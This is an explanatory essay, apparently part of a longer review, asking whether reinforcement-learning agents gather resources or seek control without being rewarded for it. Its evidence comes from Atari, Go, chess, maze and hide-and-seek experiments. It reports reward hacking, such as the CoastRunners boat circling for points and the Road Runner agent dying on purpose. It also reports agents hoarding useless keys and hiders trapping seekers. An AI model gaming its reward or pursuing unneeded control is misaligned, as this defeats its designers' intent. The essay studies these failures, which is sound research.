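Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network uses the last few screens to estimate the total discounted reward that would follow each joystick action. They trained the same design with the same settings on seven games, including Pong and Seaquest, and nothing in the program referred to collecting.

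Mnih and colleagues used the same settings for every game, which was difficult because scores vary so much in size. Top scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Larger rewards produce larger adjustments to the network, so a learning rate that suits one game can ruin training on another. They therefore changed every positive reward to +1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, and left zeros unchanged. They warned that this could hurt performance, since the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. They also clipped rewards to between −1 and +1 in their better-known 2015 paper in Nature.

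Suppose Ms. Pac-Man has time either to eat ten pellets worth 10 points each or to chase a ghost worth 1,600 points. The ghost is worth 16 times as much as the pellets in the game's score. But if rewards are clipped to a maximum of 1, the pellets bring a total reward of 10 and the ghost brings 1, so the agent does better to collect the pellets. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that if every reward in a game is larger than 1, a clipped agent maximises how often it scores and ignores how much. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) adds that clipped agents usually get good scores anyway, because this behaviour happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

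Restoring the original rewards changes what agents pursue. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, trained an improved DQN on 57 games, once with clipping and once with the true rewards. In the second version, a method called Pop-Art rescaled the network's learning targets automatically, which kept training stable without hiding the differences between rewards. The clipped agent cared no more about ghosts than about pellets. The agent with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts, and scored higher. (Van Hasselt and colleagues value a pellet at 25 points, whereas the game's manual gives 10, but a ghost is worth far more on either figure.)

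This comes close to the experiment missing for OpenAI Five. The game stayed the same, the reward sizes changed, and the agent pursued different targets. The rescaling method also differed, and van Hasselt and colleagues give no counts of ghosts or pellets eaten. Still, rescaling alone would hardly explain why the agent began pursuing the one target whose relative value had risen.

Van Hasselt and colleagues' results for Time Pilot, an aerial shooting game, are less clear-cut. The agent with the true rewards learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which earned more points in the long run. The researchers attributed this partly to the agents' short foresight. Both used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a horizon of about seven seconds if an agent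 chooses an action every four frames, as is standard. The agent with the true rewards did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games.

Later researchers found other ways to handle large rewards. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that several large-scale agents, including the record-setting Agent57, compress large rewards instead of clipping them, so a ghost still counts for more than a pellet. But clipping is still used. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) describes agents that learn from rewards of −1, 0 and +1 but are judged on the raw score, so a reader who sees only the published scores could easily assume that the agents had learned to maximise them. These agents also receive a bonus scaled to the average size of the clipped rewards, which makes it smaller in games where points are rare.

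### Points without progress

A score can also lead an agent away from a game's apparent goal. The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that is not an Atari title. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players earn points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

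The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

The targets didn't make the boat faster or stronger or help it in the race in any other way, so the reward for hitting them is the only plausible reason it circled. OpenAI did not report training an agent on finishing position alone, but such an agent would have had no reason to stay in the lagoon. The example shows that training reinforces whatever behavior is rewarded, even if the designers intended something else. It is weaker evidence of what capable agents tend to do, although people sometimes mention it alongside power-seeking for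 that purpose.

An Atari agent playing Road Runner used a similar trick. It deliberately died before entering a level where points were harder to earn at first, which let it score on the easier level again (Turner, 2022, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*). Bellemare and colleagues tested learning agents on Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, which take points away. None did as well as a policy of doing nothing, which in effect refused to play and so lost no points. In Tennis, a player can put off losing indefinitely by never serving, so the software needs a time limit to end such games.

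The same kind of reward can make an agent collect points in a loop or refuse to play, depending on whether the game mostly gives points or mostly takes them away.

### Removing the score

Taking away the score leaves an Atari agent with no reward, so researchers have to substitute another. Some reward the agent for control over its surroundings, and others reward it for novelty. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a form of novelty, rewarding the agent when it failed to predict what would happen next. They tested this in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games.

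The program first turns each screen x into a shorter list of numbers φ(x), its features. A forecasting network f takes the current screen and the agent's action, and predicts the features of the next screen. The reward is the squared error of that prediction:

r_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_(t+1))‖²

Suppose two features describe the screen. The network predicts (0.2, 0.5), the agent picks up a key, and the true features are (0.2, 0.9). The reward is the squared error, 0.4², or 0.16. The network trains along with the agent, so after many such pickups it might predict (0.2, 0.85), and the reward drops to 0.0025. The curiosity reward is therefore large for the first few keys and then almost zero.

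Burda and colleagues also hid the end of each game from the agent, so dying only changed what was on the screen. They point out that the end-of-game signal can otherwise leak information about the score. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that gets +1 for every step it stays alive will score highly without any reward for bricks.

The agents scored better than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the program computed the features. A chart in the same paper, which judges each game by scores over most of the training run, gives 67% and 71%. In some games, the agents scored comparably to agents trained on points.

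But random play is easy to beat. In Asterix, Bellemare and colleagues scored 650 by repeating a single joystick action for the whole game, compared with 288 for random actions and 620 for a human beginner. An agent can beat the random score by learning almost any consistent behavior, so the percentages do not show that curiosity made agents good at collecting in three-quarters of the games. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents scored worse than random play. Burda and colleagues do not break the results down by whether a game has anything to collect.

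The agents also learned to stay alive, although they had no reward for survival and no signal that a game had ended. Burda and colleagues explain that dying sends the agent back to the beginning, which it has seen so often that it can predict nearly everything there. In Breakout, death restores the neat wall of bricks, whereas a long game leaves an irregular pattern that is harder to predict. Survival was useful because it led to screens that gave more reward. This is a better example of instrumental convergence than anything the same agents did with pickups, but a modest one, because the game's own restart made dying less rewarding.

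### Does a pickup reward curiosity directly?

When an agent picks up an object, the object disappears from the screen, the score display may change, and a key may appear in the player's inventory. Curiosity could reward the agent for causing these changes, and so still reward it for collecting. If so, the agents' points would be weak evidence of how they gather without reward.

The agents are rewarded for changes that the forecasting network cannot yet predict, and a pellet that disappears whenever Ms. Pac-Man reaches it soon becomes easy to predict. If every visible change earned the same reward, agents should have collected the most when the network predicted raw pixels, because each altered pixel would count directly. Those agents did badly in every environment where Burda and colleagues tried them, probably because small, irrelevant details swamped the prediction error and a disappearing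 pellet added little to it.

Pong helps distinguish agents that seek surprise from agents that seek points. During training, the curiosity-driven agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximising bounces of the ball rather than points. When they put curiosity-driven agents on both sides, the rallies eventually grew so long that the game software broke down, cycling through background colours and no longer responding to the players. Agents seeking points would have tried to end the rallies, but these agents prolonged them, presumably because a moving ball is harder to predict.

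Another reason points and novelty usually go together, Burda and colleagues suggest, is that designers arrange games to lead players onward, so rewards tend to be where there is something new to see. In Super Mario Bros., a curiosity-driven agent found 11 levels, along with secret rooms and boss enemies. An agent exploring a game like this will pass many of the things designers wanted players to find, and may pick them up even if it isn't rewarded for collecting them.

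The sceptic is therefore partly right. Curiosity rewards an agent for picking up objects, but only while the pickups are surprising, and it rewards many other things as well. If an agent trained without the game score kept collecting objects long after they had become predictable, its behaviour would be harder to explain by curiosity, unless the objects led to something new.

### Keys without a score

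Keys in Montezuma's Revenge do lead to something new, because they open doors to other rooms. An agent acting at random takes the first key about once in a few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the first room about once in a few million. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used this game to test another reward for novelty. A network f with fixed random weights converts each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ trains to reproduce them. The agent's bonus is the remaining error:

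bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The error is small for screens like those the second network has trained on, and larger for unfamiliar ones. Unlike the earlier curiosity reward, the bonus doesn't depend on predicting what happens next, which avoids a known weakness. In the same game, an agent with a prediction-based bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because the software sometimes repeated its last action at random, making it impossible to predict which side of the boundary it would land on. It averaged 400 points, the value of one key and one door, even though it was also rewarded for the score.

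Agents trained on the random-network bonus alone, with no reward for points, consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one found 21. In the setting where agents explored most, the best game in four of five runs scored 6,700 points. The average human score is 4,753, and an agent trained only on the score averaged 2,497, but these averages are not directly comparable to best-game scores.

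These agents had learned to take keys without being rewarded for them. Burda and colleagues attribute the rising scores to the agent needing keys to reach more interesting rooms, which makes the keys' value strictly instrumental. They also report that the agent had no incentive to keep handling objects once this became repetitive, so its scores did not stay high. An agent rewarded with points has a reason to take the same jewel in every game throughout training. The agents trained without score rewards showed no such surplus gathering, and if anything they gathered less over time.

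The agent still receives a direct reward for collecting, though. In a recorded game in which an agent passed through 17 rooms and collected gems, keys, a sword and an amulet, its bonus jumped when it picked up certain objects, most of all when it first took a torch. The bonus also jumped when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. The game displays the keys a player is holding, so even a familiar room may look slightly new to an agent that has just found one, and this could be part of why keys attract it.

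To test whether agents take keys because the pickup looks new or because keys open doors to new rooms, an experimenter could add keys that open nothing, or hide the key display from the networks that compute the bonus. If agents still learned to fetch working keys when the pickup no longer looked new, the rooms behind the doors would be the reason. Burda and colleagues report neither test. Access to rooms is the more likely explanation for most of the key-taking, given the large gains in rooms explored, since an agent rewarded only for the novelty of the pickup would have no reason to carry the key to a door.

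The agents rewarded for both points and novelty had trouble with a different part of the game. The first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door but works only once, and the last room lies behind two doors. To get there, an agent has to save two keys and walk past easier doors that would give it points at once. The agents rarely did this, because the score pushed them to spend keys too early. Burda and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 for the score, so opening a door 1,000 steps later is worth only 37% as much, and the agent may die before reaching it. They judge that the bonus for the unexplored rooms was too small to make up for this.

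## Chess and Go programs rewarded only for the result

The rules of chess award nothing for capturing pieces. A player wins only by checkmate, an attack on the king that it cannot escape. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the result alone, receiving +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero started from random play, knew only the rules and saw no human games, so neither rewards for capturing or keeping pieces nor imitation can explain how it treats its pieces. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

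AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast v of the result, between −1 and 1. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore possible continuations and favours moves that lead to high forecasts. After the game, training compares the forecasts with the actual result z and adjusts the network to reduce the error (z − v)². If positions with an extra rook tend to end in wins, the forecasts for such positions rise, which is the only way the network learns that a rook is valuable.

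Programmers of older chess programs supplied that knowledge themselves. Stockfish scored a position by adding up hand-written features, including a point value for each type of piece, piece mobility and king safety. Its developers set the weights partly by hand and by automatic tuning. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), all the strong chess programs before AlphaZero relied on game-specific rules of this kind.

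Stockfish's piece values worked more like a potential than like OpenAI Five's payment for gold, which the agent kept. Stockfish scored the positions at the end of each line of play it searched, so winning a knight and then losing one cancelled out. But people had still decided roughly how much a knight was worth.

### Looking for material inside AlphaZero

Chess players call the pieces on the board material. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for this concept inside the network, using simple formulas called probes. Each of the network's 20 main layers turns a position into 16,384 numbers. A probe tries to predict a known quantity c, such as one side's lead in material, from a weighted sum of those numbers:

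ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

McGrath and colleagues fitted the weights on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They penalised large weights so that each probe drew on only a small part of the layer. A probe scores 1 if it predicts the quantity perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. They repeated the fitting and testing for every layer and for copies of the network saved during a million training steps, to see when in training and in which layers each concept appeared.

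Probes could count one side's pieces at any stage, even from the raw board, which shows where the pieces are. They could predict the difference between the two sides' material only after the network had trained, and they did better in deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers contain a compact evaluation of material, and not just a record of where the pieces stand.

A successful probe shows that a layer contains some information, but the network may not use it. McGrath and colleagues therefore tried to predict the network's forecast of the result from a few chess concepts. Material began to matter first, from about step 16,000 of training, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from about step 32,000. When the researchers used only the differences in the number of each type of piece, after about 128,000 steps the weights approached the values people commonly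 give the pieces. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations, which do not prove that the network's representation of material causes its choices.

The games are better evidence on that point. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, compared saved versions of AlphaZero by looking at 100 games from each pairing, before he had seen the other results. He judged that the version from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely and lost games through bad exchanges against the version from step 32,000, which evaluated material soundly. The version from step 64,000 could beat the step 32,000 version with long-term sacrifices, giving up pieces for an attack on the king.

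### What the pieces were worth

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, put numbers on this. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants with small rule changes, always with the same settings and the same reward. For each version they took positions from 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at one second per move. They then fitted a formula that predicts the result z from the piece counts alone:

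g = tanh(w₀ + w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q)

Each d is a player's lead in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens, and tanh maps the total to between −1 and 1. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives that piece's value in pawns.

| Rules | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess, usual human values | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Ordinary chess, AlphaZero | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
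| Pawns can move two squares from anywhere | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

AlphaZero, rewarded only for results, arrived at nearly the same piece values as human players. These figures describe how much each piece contributed to winning in AlphaZero's games, not what the network had learned about it. But McGrath and colleagues fitted piece values to the network's own forecasts and also got close to the usual ones.

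The variants are more relevant to instrumental value. In ordinary chess, giving up a knight for two pawns loses the equivalent of about one pawn. If pawns can move sideways, the same trade gains about 0.2 of a pawn, and Tomašev and colleagues often saw AlphaZero make such trades. AlphaZero's reward was the same, but its play changed because pawns had become more useful. A fixed reward for each captured piece would have discouraged these trades.

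*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study in which four leading grandmasters were taught some of AlphaZero's chess ideas, reports that the program puts less emphasis on material than people do.

One of the variants allows players to capture their own pieces, which can clear a line for an attack or an escape route for the king. AlphaZero did this in 52.5% of games. Of the pieces it captured this way, 87% were pawns and about 1% were queens. Tomašev and colleagues say that the queen captures were mostly unnecessary and came in positions AlphaZero was already winning. Its reward was undiscounted and depended only on the result, so it received the same reward for a win however long the game took and whether or not it still had its queen. A program rewarded for material would probably not have given up its queen for nothing.

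### Giving up territory when ahead

In Go, players place stones on a board and try to control more of it than their opponent. Each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround at the end of the game (Wu 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). The player who moves second gets extra points, typically 7.5, as compensation, and the higher total wins. Territory is therefore the resource, but a program rewarded only for winning gets the same +1 whether it wins by half a point or by 50.

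In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat (2017) reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, said afterwards that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning rather than its margin, so it takes the path it rates safest. Its match against Lee Sedol the year before could not show this, because every game ended in a resignation before the players counted the score. Andy Okun, who reported from the Ke match, wrote that AlphaGo had let Ke get that close.

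Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) write in *SAI* that AlphaGo is known to play inferior moves in the endgame, and they attribute this to its win-or-loss reward. When the chance of winning is already very high or very low, good and bad moves leave it almost unchanged, so the program can't tell them apart. This is more direct evidence that AlphaGo gave points away than a narrow win, since an evenly fought game can also end by half a point.

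Their model of the chance of winning shows how quickly territory loses its value:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the expected lead in points after compensation, x is any extra bonus points, and β measures how certain that lead is. With β = 1 and no bonus, two more points raise the chance of winning from 62% to 92% for a player who is half a point ahead, but by only 0.004 percentage points for a player who is ten points ahead. A program that searches a limited number of continuations can easily miss such a small difference.

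A program rewarded only for winning may give up points to avoid a risk, as Hassabis described, or lose them through careless moves because they make no difference to the result. The careless moves are clearer evidence against surplus gathering, because the program gets nothing in return for the points it loses.

AlphaGo also treated territory as a means to winning earlier in the game. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes a game in which its opponent held three corners, while AlphaGo had little secure territory but had stones that influenced the whole board. In another game, AlphaGo accepted a position at the edge worth only four points, which most players would reject, to keep its opponent's stones apart. The original AlphaGo learned from human games before it trained for wins, so these games are a less clean test than AlphaZero's chess. But they show a program breaking with human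 habits about territory when it forecast a better chance of winning.

### KataGo's payment for the margin

KataGo, an open-source Go program, adds a term for the size of the win. Its developer, Wu, wanted it to be more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games, in which the weaker player gets a head start. Analysts want to know the best move even when a game is already decided, and a program that ignores the margin gives poor advice in such positions. In a handicap game, the stronger side starts so far behind that a program rewarded only for winning would have trouble judging which of its moves is better.

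If x is the final lead in points, KataGo's search tries to maximise the sum of two terms:

u_win = +1 if x > 0, and −1 if x < 0

u_score = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

In these formulas b is the width of the board, normally 19, and x₀ is the lead that the network predicts before each search. The constant c sets how much the score matters. In the main training run, Wu started with c = 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days.

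The arctan curve is steepest in the middle and flattens on both sides. Wu chose this shape so that KataGo would take likely, simple gains near the expected score without playing for large, improbable ones. The program centres the curve on the expected score before every search, so the next point always has some value. At c = 0.4, that point is worth about as much as two-thirds of a percentage point in the chance of winning, whether KataGo is level or 30 points ahead.

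Suppose a program expects to win by 10.5 points and has a 99% chance of winning. A safe move keeps that chance but gives up two points. A riskier move gains five points but lowers the chance of winning to 98%. For simplicity, assume that any loss would be by half a point.

| | Safe move | Risky move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 99% | 98% |
| Margin if it wins | 8.5 | 15.5 |
| Average reward for the result | 0.98 | 0.96 |
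| Average score term | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Total with the score term | 0.95 | 1.02 |

A program rewarded only for the result plays the safe move and gives up the two points. With KataGo's score term, it plays the risky move, and would do so as long as that move's chance of winning was at least 95%. The extra territory doesn't help it win, so in this position the score term makes the program gather more than it needs.

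But KataGo's score term always lies between −0.4 and +0.4, while a win and a loss differ by 2, so a certain win is always worth more than a certain loss, whatever the margins. The hand-chosen rewards in Gym-μRTS had no such limit, and a losing agent could collect more reward than a winning one. KataGo's score term also counts only the lead at the end of the game, so the program gains nothing from points that it wins and then loses again.

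Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. This made learning noticeably more efficient, because the predictions show which part of the board the network misjudged. But they are not rewards, so a program could learn to predict territory very well without playing for more of it than it needs to win.

An agent can also gather surplus points without a different reward in training. Morandin and colleagues trained their program, SAI, on wins and losses in Go on a small board, but varied the compensation for the second player. The network therefore learned how the chance of winning depends on the lead. When SAI is well ahead, it can choose moves as if it had to win by more. At the most extreme setting, it treats every position as balanced and plays for every point. The researchers found that SAI played fewer inferior moves than Leela Zero, a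 similar program that considers only its chance of winning. The difference came from what SAI maximised when choosing a move, which the designers could adjust after training.

### When spare points are useful

Points beyond those needed to win can still be useful. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a mailing-list reply to Wu's paper, Sheppard (2019) recalls that older Go programs, which judged positions by playing semi-random games to the end, did better when they maximised wins than when they maximised points, because an occasional huge win does not make up for many narrow losses. But programs that considered only wins gave away points and sometimes lost games they should have won. Sheppard and other programmers responded by using the margin of victory as a tiebreaker, much as KataGo does.

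A larger lead protects a player against its own later mistakes. A program rewarded only for winning would keep that protection if it correctly estimated how likely it was to make mistakes. When it gives points away and then loses, it has stopped gathering them too soon. The programs' indifference to margin is therefore partly a forecasting error, and a program that forecast better might keep somewhat more territory.

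AlphaZero and AlphaGo show that instrumental gathering can stop when it no longer helps, but not that it always will. A win has a fixed value and these programs could become almost certain of it, so more resources eventually stopped helping. They also searched ahead before every move. An agent that acts directly on trained habits, as OpenAI Five did, might go on gathering for longer.

### Pieces and territory in the rules

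Chess and Go make material and territory valuable by design, so a strong program can be expected to learn to acquire them. This seriously weakens Go as evidence that agents seek resources without being rewarded for them. The player with more points wins, so a reward for winning is already a reward for territory, given all at once for having more than the opponent. The evidence that programs stop seeking territory once they have enough to win is unaffected, because the rules give no benefit for extra points and the programs rewarded only for winning did not pursue them.

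This objection applies less to chess. The rules don't decide the winner by counting pieces, and a player can win by sacrificing a queen. AlphaZero had to learn from results that material usually helps to give checkmate. The objection still limits how far the finding extends, because the rules determine what each piece can do, and the piece values shifted when Tomašev and colleagues changed the rules. AlphaZero's piece values are good evidence that an agent rewarded only for winning can learn what a resource is worth in a game where it is useful, but they can't show how common such games are.

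## Agents never paid for the objects they collect

AlphaGo received no reward for extra territory, and it stopped gathering territory once it had enough to win. Agents in three other experiments also received no direct reward for the objects they handled: keys in a maze, boxes and ramps in hide-and-seek, and materials such as wood in a survival game. The agents in the maze kept collecting keys after doing so had stopped helping them.

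### Keys with no chests left to open

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in a maze. The agent picks up a key by touching it, and each chest it opens uses up one key. It opens a chest by touching it while holding a key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys. Ngo and colleagues use this kind of experiment as their example of needless gathering.

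The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it headed for the pictures in the top right corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying. It then spent the rest of the game trying to reach them and left the remaining chests closed.

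Langosco and colleagues did not count the useless keys. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the experiment with fixed numbers of objects. Their standard training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could open at most 3 chests in either type of maze. Opening a chest earned a reward of 1, and a game ended once the agent had opened every chest it could, or after 128 steps. Agents trained only in the standard mazes did well in them but poorly in the test mazes. The agents that scored worst in the test mazes also tended to carry the most keys.

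An extra key is not always a sign of waste, because an agent can't walk over a key without picking it up, and collecting two keys on one trip can be quicker than coming back for the second. The low scores are better evidence of waste, because they show that agents opened fewer chests because they were collecting keys.

A detour for useless keys only slightly reduces the agent's return if it still has time to open the chests. Both experiments used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 50-step detour before the last chest reduces that chest's value from 1 to about 0.95. If the game ends during the detour, the agent gets no reward for that chest.

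An agent can gather more of a resource than it can use, even when it was never rewarded for collecting it. In the training mazes, each key was worth almost as much as a chest because it let the agent open one more. A fourth key is useless in a maze with 3 chests, but the agent collected it anyway, probably because keys were always useful in training.

### Did the agent just learn to go to keys?

The agent may have learned only to go to keys. In the training mazes, an agent that heads for keys and opens chests along the way gets nearly as much reward as one that also checks how many chests are left, so the agent had almost no reason to learn to check. Langosco and colleagues similarly describe the behaviour as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this was easier to learn because an agent succeeds at collecting keys more often than at opening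 chests.

The trips to the corner of the screen support this reading, because an agent that collected keys to open chests would have no reason to chase a picture of a key it already held.

Agents in the same study also had habits unrelated to resources. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Another agent had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. A tendency to seek resources can't explain the maze failure, because a corner isn't a resource, but training in too narrow a range of situations explains all three failures.

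Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how narrow the training had to be to make agents collect too many keys, by varying the share of training mazes with more keys than chests. With ordinary training, the agents kept making this mistake until that share reached about 10%. In a version with cheese in the corner, the habit of going to the corner was about as hard to prevent. It also took about 10% of mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

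A few such mazes may not be enough to train away the habit of collecting useless keys. Suppose the habit makes the agent miss one chest in every maze where keys are plentiful. If these make up 1% of the training mazes, the agent loses an average of 0.01 chests per maze, out of about 3, so training does very little to discourage the habit. If they make up 10%, the average loss is 0.1 chests.

This probably also explains part of the difference from AlphaGo. In self-play, a Go program encounters many positions in which one side has already won and more territory is useless, whereas the maze agents in the original experiment never encountered a useless key before the test.

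Training can also focus on the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that wastes time on spare keys then gets more practice in mazes with spare keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods of this kind. The most advanced one largely prevented the problem when it calculated each maze's best score exactly, even if only one maze in 100,000 had plentiful keys. When it had to estimate the best score from earlier games, it did worse than ordinary training. The agents rarely opened all the chests by chance in mazes with plentiful keys, so the estimates were too low.

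Looking inside the network could help show whether the agent approaches keys out of habit or because it predicts that they will bring reward. Langosco and colleagues examined a CoinRun agent's forecast of future reward. The forecast was highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, although the forecast was highest just in front of the wall. The part of the network that chose actions had learned a different target from the part that forecast reward. A similar test could show whether the maze agent's forecast rises when it picks up a useless key, but Langosco and colleagues ran theirs only on CoinRun.

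Even if the agent only learned to go to keys, the result gives some support to Ngo and colleagues' argument that training can make acquiring resources a goal in its own right, because the keys became a target through having been useful. But the experiment is weak evidence about what more capable agents would do, since an agent that understood what keys were for could have stopped collecting them.

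### Locking away boxes and ramps

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers, in an area with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can drag objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers can't move and no agent receives any reward.

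| Situation | Each hider's reward | Each seeker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No seeker can see any hider | +1 | −1 |
| A seeker can see at least one hider | −1 | +1 |
| The agent itself goes too far outside an 18-metre square | −10 | −10 |

The rewards for hiding and seeing apply at every step after the preparation period, so the penalty for leaving the play area cancels ten steps of successful hiding. Nothing in the reward refers to boxes or ramps. The agents nevertheless learned to use both, in six stages:

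| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From early in training |
| Forts | Hiders pull boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramps | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
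| Box surfing | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a fort | Later still |

The timings are approximate. Baker and colleagues also report that their default model took 132 million games to reach ramp defence.

The hiders learned to take useful objects, move them out of the seekers' reach and lock them, although the reward depended only on whether a seeker could see a hider. This could reasonably be cited as unrewarded resource control. The hiders also learned to share the work. During preparation, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

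The experiment shows that agents can learn to control objects without a reward for it. But the order of the stages suggests that the hiders took control only when it helped them hide. They learned to put the ramps out of reach soon after the seekers learned to climb them. About 270 million games later, the seekers began to ride boxes, and the hiders learned to lock every box only after that. If controlling objects had been a goal in itself, the hiders would have had no reason to wait until the seekers used them.

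Hiders who locked every box weren't necessarily hoarding either. The game had at most 11 objects, and a seeker could use a ramp or a loose box to get into a fort. The hiders could earn at most 1 per step however many objects they locked, and small teams often didn't have time to lock them all.

Baker and colleagues tested trained agents with more boxes and ramps than they had seen in training, but measured the hiders' reward rather than how many objects the hiders locked. A test for surplus control could run the same frozen network in a game without seekers, or add objects that are no use to either team. If the hiders still spent the preparation period locking everything, they would resemble the maze agent that collected useless keys.

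One simpler version of the game did have a reward term for objects. Both teams lost reward if they took an object out of the play area, so hiders would be penalised for getting rid of the ramp that way. Ramps could not be locked. The hiders dragged the ramp into a room with them and blocked the doors with boxes. The penalty may have influenced where they put the ramp, but it gave them no reason to take it.

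### Food the agents were paid to eat

Baker and colleagues also tried versions that gave hiders extra reward for eating food, but only when the whole team was out of sight. In one version, each piece of food disappeared when a hider reached it, and a new piece appeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the play area's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort to protect themselves.

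A direct reward was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for these agents to secure a resource. They took control of unrewarded boxes because the boxes helped them hide, and they left rewarded food alone when guarding it was too hard.

In another version, seekers earned a reward of 3 for each piece of food they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation period and walled them in with boxes, leaving the food unguarded. Trapping the seekers earned no reward of its own, and it is a more striking example of unrewarded control than locking the ramps. But the hiders' reward depended almost entirely on stopping the seekers, so trapping them was very close to the task itself.

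### Rewarding influence over the future

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) describes agents that gathered materials and made tools with no reward for either. The agents played Crafter, a small survival game in which players collect resources, craft tools, fight enemies, and have to eat and drink. Like the curiosity-driven Atari agents, they needed another reward in place of the game's score, and the researchers chose empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its future.

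The measure uses a set of skills, which are different ways of behaving that the agent can choose between. If Z is the chosen skill and S₊ is a later state of the game, the empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s)

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much the later state reveals about which skill the agent chose. S₀ is the state in which the skill begins. The maximum is over all sets of skills the agent could learn.

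Suppose an agent has four equally likely skills. If it has no wood and can't find any, all four may end with the same empty inventory. Someone who sees the inventory then learns nothing about which skill the agent used, so the agent's empowerment is 0 bits. If it has wood and a crafting table, one skill might end with a sword, one with a pickaxe, one with a sapling and one with the wood unused. The inventory then identifies the skill, so the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. The agent gets more reward for reaching the second situation, although it gets no reward for the wood itself.

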